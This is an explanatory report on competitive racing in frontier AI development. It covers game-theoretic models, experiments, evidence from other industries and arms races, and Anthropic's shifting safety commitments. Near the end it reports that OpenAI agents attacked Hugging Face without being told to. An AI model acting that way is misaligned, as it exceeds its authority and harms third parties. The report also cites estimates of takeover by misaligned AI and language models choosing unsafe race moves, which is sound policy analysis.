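If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. The firms need little trust here because racing is so dangerous. If a race lasted twenty months on average instead of twelve, they would race until disaster unless each put the chance that its rival was rational above 38%. Trust therefore matters most when the technology is dangerous enough to make stopping together worthwhile, but not so dangerous that almost any chance of cooperation is worth taking.

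Faster detection can also make it harder for firms to stop, so a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In the example, if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8%, they can stop together when detection takes three years on average, but not when it takes one. Stopping becomes possible again below about six months, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow before much harm is done.

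These results change if the danger outlasts development. A model already in use, or one that thieves could copy, may remain dangerous after its developer stops building better ones. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher level of permanent danger can prolong the race. Suppose firms discount the future at 5% a year, and each further year of development adds one percentage point to the permanent yearly hazard. If the hazard is already 1%, a firm stops once another year of progress would raise its profits by less than about 17%. At a hazard of 20%, it continues until the gain falls below 4%, because it is already less likely to survive to earn future profits and so loses less when the danger rises. These firms slow down because they expect the danger to grow, so a constant danger, however severe, does not slow them at all.

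### Why information helps in one model and harms in another

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals makes disaster more likely. Quick information usually helps in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, but the results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information.

Teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are, so they know whether cutting corners might change the result, but they cannot react to a rival's caution. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see what their rivals are doing. One firm can therefore slow down first, expecting its rival to notice and slow down too. A firm that speeds ahead also knows that its rival will respond.

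Information about a company's restraint may be hard to separate from information about its strength. If a company publishes a test score for each new model, rivals learn how strong it is and, over a series of scores, whether it is speeding up. An outside evaluator could separate the two by confirming only that the company is within an agreed limit. Rivals would then learn little about how capable its best model is, but they would still need to trust the evaluator.

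### How much slower would developers go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between racing and a common limit on speed. Gan models three companies as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

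The companies also compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee victory.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Time to the final level | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
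| Separate choices, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company can refuse to slow down even when it faces a 75% chance of losing everything. Suppose one of three racing companies considers arriving a month later. The delay would lower the total hazard by about 2.75 percentage points, which is worth about 2.75% of the company's expected payoff. But the company would lose 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize and 0.25% because its profits would come later, so the gains and losses cancel out. The delay would protect the other two companies just as much, but the company ignores this hazard externality.

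The prize and the externality reinforce each other. Without the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. If the prize remains but each company accounts for the full hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%. Neither alone would make companies spend half their compute on capability research.

One company slowing down reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If a single company slows to the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one the common rule would bring. More safety work also reduces the risk much less without a common rule on speed. If all three companies raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they race harder, and the risk is still 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be 4.1%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord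 of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, to leave the race as fast as before.

In the model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow the companies as much as a common rule would. No company could gain a lead by moving faster, and any research would move all three closer to danger together. Real publications are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors.

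These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the competition until the model produced that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to race this fast, but it cannot show that they would. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

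The common rule's result also depends on compute doubling every six months. Over 69 months, compute would grow about 2,900-fold, which is how companies that spend almost nothing on capability research still reach the final level. If compute grew more slowly, the dates would change.

The calibration fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed or the risk is below about 11.8%, because no strength of competition then leads companies to spend exactly half their compute on capability research. Companies still race in these cases. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the period to 12 months, the companies put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows. When the risk is low, a month's delay prevents so little harm that companies would spend more than half their compute on it even without a prize for speed.

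### Disagreement about the danger

Developers respond to the danger they believe in, and estimates vary widely. Gan cites one researcher's estimate of 75% for a transition with almost no safety effort, a forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures estimate different things, and none measures how much danger racing adds. But if a developer used the survey figures as its estimate of that added danger, it would be well inside the prisoner's dilemma in the two-player table.

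The level of risk at which the dilemma ends depends on how bad a developer considers the disaster. The table counts disaster as zero, the same as going out of business. If each developer counted it as a loss of 10, racing would stop being the better response to a careful rival at a risk of about 8%. Grace's objection is therefore much stronger for people who care about the survival of humanity than for people who care mainly about their company. Grace noted in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to mind whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may mind a great deal.

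Competitors may also disagree about the risk. Suppose that, with the table's original payoffs, one developer puts the risk at 10% and its rival puts it at 50%. The first races whatever its rival does. The rival would much prefer that both pace, but it expects the first to race, so it races too, because that gets it 1 instead of the 0.5 it would get by pacing. In this example a single optimist is enough to start a race, and adding more companies makes it more likely that at least one is an optimist.

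Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. For the race to slow down, the people who decide how fast to develop AI must share this concern. If the optimist in the example raised its estimate of the risk from 10% to 40%, it too would prefer to go slowly if its rival did the same, as the heads of some AI companies say they would. Each would still race until it had reason to believe the other would slow down.

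## Evidence from experiments, other industries and past arms races

Formal models show when competitors would gain by cutting safety, but people do not always act in their own interest. Nobody can rerun AI development with less competition and compare the results, so the closest evidence comes from laboratory games, industries where the amount of competition varies, and earlier arms races.

### A race played for money

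*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, put people into a simple version of the race. The 340 participants who completed the experiment, all recruited online, played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, a player chose either a safe step, which moved the company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5 and paid slightly more. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2.

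Only the winner could lose what it had earned in the race by taking unsafe steps. Its chance of losing everything was the share of its steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had taken half its steps unsafely had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table gives the average points for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column gives the share of steps after the first round that participants took unsafely.

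| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Lone unsafe player | Its safe rival | Both always unsafe | Unsafe steps people took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At 10%, a player does better by taking unsafe steps whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which being unsafe is the better choice only against an unsafe rival.

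Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two predictions before collecting any data, and both failed. They expected fewer unsafe steps at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task to play differently from more cautious people. At 90%, a winner who played like the average participant had about an even chance of losing everything, although two players who trusted each other could have had 59 points each with no risk.

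The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would take an unsafe step were more than twice as high after a rival had taken one, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were ahead took fewer unsafe steps if both sides had just played safe. The p-value was 0.048, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time if position had no effect. The p-value rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to take unsafe steps.

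Researchers who look at many patterns will find some by chance, and a p-value calculated afterwards does not correct for the other patterns they might have reported. An exploratory result is therefore mainly a reason to run another experiment. The copying result deserves more confidence than the one about falling behind, because it was strong in every version of the main analysis and people also tend to copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. However, it narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, and it cannot establish cause and effect because each rival's moves were responses to earlier play.

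Similar caution applies to the higher figure at 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing their first results, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

A bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival. Without a group of people who developed their technology alone, we cannot tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Some people may have thought £2 was worth a gamble. The game also had no bystanders, so it left out the hazard externality, which is central to the racing argument.

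### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe steps ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk far more than people did, almost always taking unsafe steps when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

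When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the share of unsafe steps rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in one further model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are a reason for caution about using language models as stand-ins for human competitors. They also suggest that if a company let a model make such decisions, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could matter as much as the incentives.

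### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) used this field in *Race to the Bottom* to measure how competition affects the quality of research when careers are at stake. They took their data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when a team collected its data, when it submitted its result and how good the result is. They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first published for its protein.

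Hill and Stein's quality score combined three measures: how detailed the experimental data are, how well the proposed shape fits data the team had set aside as a check, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. They counted a race whenever a second team had submitted the same protein before the first team's structure became public. But scientists also hurry when they expect rivals who turn out not to exist. Because teams should expect more rivals for more promising structures, Hill and Stein also predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

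They compared structures near the top of this ranking with those near the bottom. The promising structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race, and teams finished them about two and a half months sooner. These structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure to roughly the 24th percentile.

The gap might exist because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size shrank it by only about 10%, but size is not the only source of difficulty. For a better test, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had less reason to hurry, since only 19% of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% of other scientists'. For unpromising proteins, the two kinds of team produced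 work of similar quality. As proteins became more promising, quality fell in both, but by 0.4 standard deviations more among the scientists competing for credit. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition, assuming that the extra difficulty of promising proteins is the same for everyone.

They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told that a rival team was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, but much of what they give up under pressure may also be time spent on improvements that no checklist covers.

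Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. The first improved version of a structure appeared 3.1 years after the original on average, and it usually required a completely new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The range is wide because they had to guess what an experiment costs and which repeat experiments were done to fix rushed work. Competition may also make scientists work harder, so they do not conclude that science would be better off with less of it.

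For a time, a custom in the field kept such races in check without a treaty or a regulator. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, usually the hardest step in determining its structure, other scientists left that protein alone. The custom broke down as more scientists competed for fewer unsolved proteins, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

### Industries where competition reduced safety

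In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a garage that fails a car may lose years of repair work from that customer. If the garage passes a car that should fail, the extra pollution harms everyone who breathes the air.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, was associated with more leniency, though the effect shrank each time. New garages, which had few regular customers to rely on, were the most lenient. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that the weakest teams cut safety most.

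Bennett and colleagues also found that competition increased leniency most where monitoring was weakest, for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Older cars had their exhaust tested at the tailpipe, and a dishonest mechanic could pass a dirty car by testing a clean one in its place. Newer cars had an onboard computer that recorded faults.

Stricter limits do not solve the problem if inspectors do not enforce them. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared carmakers' emissions with the competition they faced and found more cheating where competition was fierce. The researchers could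 not rely on laboratory measurements because Volkswagen's cars contained devices that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran.

Competition contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, even though passengers don't benefit from unsafe planes the way drivers benefited from dirty cars. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, and the following year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order it in large numbers. Boeing dropped its tentative plan for an entirely new aircraft and fitted larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically.

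Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the 737 MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it. Pilots' manuals did not mention the plane's new flight-control software. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to put cost and schedule first. The committee also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration, which had let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification.

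Competition is only one possible explanation. Boeing had just one serious rival, and its critics also point to management changes going back to the 1990s. One case is not enough to separate these causes.

### Industries where safety held up or improved

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes. New airlines entered the market, prices fell, and many people expected airlines to spend less on maintenance. *Fear of Flying?* (1992), a review by the economist Nancy Rose, found that accident rates had continued to fall. Her earlier work gave the worry some support, since less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones.

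American nuclear power went through a similar change around 2000, when regulated utilities sold nearly half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with the rest, using records of unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious rule violations. The reactors that changed hands produced more electricity after the sales. Hausman found no sign that their safety had suffered, and on some measures it had improved.

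One reason is that safety and profit often went together. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, so an owner selling at market prices has good reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. Airlines have a similar reason to avoid crashes, which are widely publicized and frighten passengers away. In emissions testing, by contrast, a garage that is more careful earns less.

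Regulators also kept their safety powers. The 1978 reform ended price controls, but the FAA could still ground an airline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant and can order a reactor to shut down. New York had rules for emissions tests too, but it relied on the garages to apply them. Aviation is heavily regulated, but the FAA had handed much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

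Liability seems to have mattered less than these differences would suggest. The 737 MAX crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by leaving out a second sensor, but the prospect of such a loss did not prevent the mistake. The cost of a disaster can influence people only if they believe the disaster is likely. American law limits what a nuclear plant's owner would have to pay after a major accident, yet safety in the industry still held up.

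Hausman's measures cover small failures, because large ones are too rare to count. An industry can improve on all of these measures while its risk of a catastrophe grows. Suppose a meltdown happens once in every 10,000 years of running a reactor. A hundred reactors would then have about a 10% chance of a meltdown in a decade. If competition doubled the meltdown rate, the chance would rise to about 18%, and the most likely outcome would still be a decade with no meltdown.

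### Arms races against imagined rivals

States in an arms race can be wrong about whether they are behind. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many American officials feared that it would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, far more than the Americans had. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, partly because of satellite photographs. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

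Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistake by boasting about their missiles. The better information ended the talk of a gap, but the arms race that the mistake had helped to start continued. Kennedy's government went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the 1960s catching up.

Fear of losing made both sides less careful. The United States kept some of its bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole fleet on the ground. One of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Three months before the Goldsboro accident, Soviet engineers were hurrying to test a new missile. Their commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, kept them working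 on it after they had fueled it, and it exploded on the launch pad, killing him and dozens of others, perhaps more than a hundred.

The American project to build an atomic bomb also began as a race. In 1939 physicists who had fled the Nazis warned that Germany might build one first. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and Germany had started a research programme. In 1942, however, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept the work small. The Allies did not know this until late 1944, when an American intelligence team examined captured papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat left the project once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

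Urgency led the Manhattan Project to accept unusual risks. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, because a labour dispute had delayed the building intended for it outside the city. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected a refusal.

Compton was more cautious about a danger to the whole world. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take a real chance of ending humanity. Hans Bethe and others calculated that such a fire was virtually impossible, and the work continued. Racing a feared enemy did not make the project's leaders ignore extinction, but physicists could settle this question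 in a few months with known laws, and the answer happened to be reassuring. If the calculation had left a 5% chance of disaster, the pressure to go ahead would have been much harder to resist.

### How well the evidence fits AI

The industry studies suggest that competition should make AI models more reliable in everyday use, as it did for reactors that had to keep running. Precautions against misuse are more like the emissions case. A company's record on ordinary failures could therefore improve while it takes a greater risk of catastrophe.

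Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, which left wreckage that investigators could examine and killed a few hundred people at worst. Correction could still be slow. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the plane might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. AI developers can learn from small accidents in the same way, but only if those accidents resemble the large ones they need to prevent.

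Of all this evidence, the study of structural biologists is probably the closest to the daily work of AI research, because it concerns skilled people who care about their work and still hurry when a rival might finish first. The direction of the effect should carry over to AI better than its size, since the quality of protein structures and the quality of AI safety tests can't be measured on a common scale. The biologists' mistakes could also be fixed, at a cost of about $120,000 each.

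The laboratory race is closer to AI development in subject but less like it in every other respect. Its players were strangers who played for about twenty minutes with a few pounds at stake, and they had no colleagues, regulators or reputation to consider. The experiment is useful mainly for showing that two players may fail to reach the safe equilibrium of an assurance game even when it is much better for both.

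Arms races resemble AI development most closely in their stakes. The missile gap and the race against a German atomic bomb show that governments can spend years racing against a threat they have badly overestimated. These cases are a poor guide to how often rivals misjudge each other, since they are famous partly because the fears proved wrong. A fair count would include races in which the rival really was close. AI companies publish far more about their progress than the Soviet Union did, which should make such large errors less likely, though they may keep their most advanced models secret for months.

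## Whether careful AI developers lose ground

The racing argument assumes that a developer who takes more care falls behind developers who take less. AI companies have published safety policies, changed them and explained why, and this record offers some evidence about whether the assumption holds. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. If caution slows developers down considerably, Anthropic is the company most likely to have fallen behind.

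### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

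The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks every frontier developer should take. Anthropic writes of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
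| Safeguards for a dangerous model are not ready | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause |
| A rival goes ahead without similar safeguards | Anthropic may relax its own | Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards but need not add stronger ones |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Anthropic pauses until its safeguards are ready | Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
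| Hackers working for a state might steal a model | Anthropic promises stronger security at higher capability levels | Stronger security is a recommendation to the whole industry |

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, because it had an exception for careless rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, trace the exception to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later broadened it to any case in which a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's danger levels without equivalent safeguards. The company used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

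Anthropic's explanation closely follows the racing argument. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. The change therefore shows that Anthropic expects to lose ground by being careful, which is weaker evidence than if it had already lost ground. A company that just wanted more freedom could give the same explanation.

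In a blog post about the change, Anthropic (2026) cited inconclusive tests and a political climate hostile to regulation, as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any company acting alone. The research institute RAND considers its highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible", and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

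The same post contains some evidence against the premise. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It did so without waiting for its rivals and found the burden reasonable.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They agree that a company acting alone faces a real problem, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise they already doubted Anthropic would keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a company that blames competition should lobby harder for rules that bind everyone.

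Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with regular published reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met at least one of these goals almost three months early, in October 2026, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters.

### Promises that depend on competitors

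Anthropic's new policy includes a promise that would suit an assurance game. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has catastrophic risk under control, it will match their precautions, and delay its own models if necessary. It also promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

These promises do not cover the case that matters most for the racing argument, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This case could easily arise, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to pausing.

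The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a similar clause. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

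The last condition stops OpenAI from weakening its safeguards to its rival's level, but how far it may weaken them still depends on the rival. A single careless developer could therefore lead several careful ones to weaken their safeguards. Both companies evidently think this could happen, though a clause written in advance does not show how often it will.

### A penalty from the government

Governments can also penalise a developer for being careful. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence contracts.

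In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by a 2–1 vote. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

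Competitors that accept the government's terms can win contracts that Anthropic cannot. However, the dispute is about what a customer may do with a finished model, and Anthropic did not lose this business by testing for longer or developing more slowly. The case is evidence that a developer can lose revenue by holding to its principles, but not that safety work slows development.

### How experts rate the danger of competition

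Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

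Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as before, and 7% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%, a smaller proportional drop. The experts may think races are easier to control than the capabilities themselves, but the researchers did not ask which measures they had in mind.

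This study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than in the racing argument. A single large hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

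The study also cannot test whether careful developers fall behind. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes companies or states more likely to release unsafe systems. The effect on safety was part of the definition, so the experts were judging how much harm such a race would do.

### Anthropic's commercial success

Anthropic's reputation for caution evidently did not scare investors away. On 19 November 2026 the company sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, down from $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

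Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced on 30 November that it was holding back new models. Share prices move for many reasons, so one rise is weak evidence that investors value caution, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

To measure how much caution has set Anthropic back, we would need to compare it with an otherwise identical company that took less care. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, Anthropic lost ground by being careful but was able to absorb the loss. Some of the caution may also have paid for itself, since businesses want models that behave predictably.

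Anthropic has never been slow, though. Its public models are among the strongest available, and its record shows that a company can add filters, tests and better security and still stay in front. That record is much weaker evidence about a company that takes an extra year over each model. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so it did not have to find out whether it could stay in front after a long delay.

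### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, through what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Companies copy a rival's safety practices to avoid losing something they want, such as talented staff. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and any company can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

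If precautions attracted better researchers, that would weaken the assumption that safety slows a team down. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a precaution would also raise the team's capability, so the team might be no slower overall.

The spread of safety policies fits Amodei's account. OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that now have one. But governments were also pushing for these policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, so it is hard to know how many would have copied Anthropic without that pressure.

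Competitors can also adopt a similar policy document much more easily than they can match a delay. Some have adopted filters against biological weapons, which is an improvement, but a filter does not require a company to slow work on its next model. Recruits and customers cannot reward precautions they never hear about. Imitation can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that companies that followed Anthropic in making commitments will now weaken theirs too.

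Amodei also acknowledges that, although the race to the top works best for the leading company, a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety. If even the best current precautions are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains do not justify the faster race to superintelligence.

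Amodei also says that a company in second place can still push its rivals to be safer, though less strongly. That makes it harder to justify staying at the very front. In Gan's model, two companies cut their capability research when the third slows down, which suggests that a leader's speed affects its rivals. Whether Anthropic has reduced the danger overall depends on how much safer it has made its rivals and how much sooner dangerous models will arrive because of it, and nobody has measured either effect.

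### Calls to slow down together

A company that fears losing ground by slowing down alone can try to persuade its rivals to slow down too. In 2026 some of the first pressure for coordination came from employees. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

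Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards AI that can do AI research by itself, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up development or cause severe harm. They recommend preparing for pacing without yet committing to it, and warn against rules that would disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

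*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and that OpenAI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. Researchers can learn far more from current models, he argues, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

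The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

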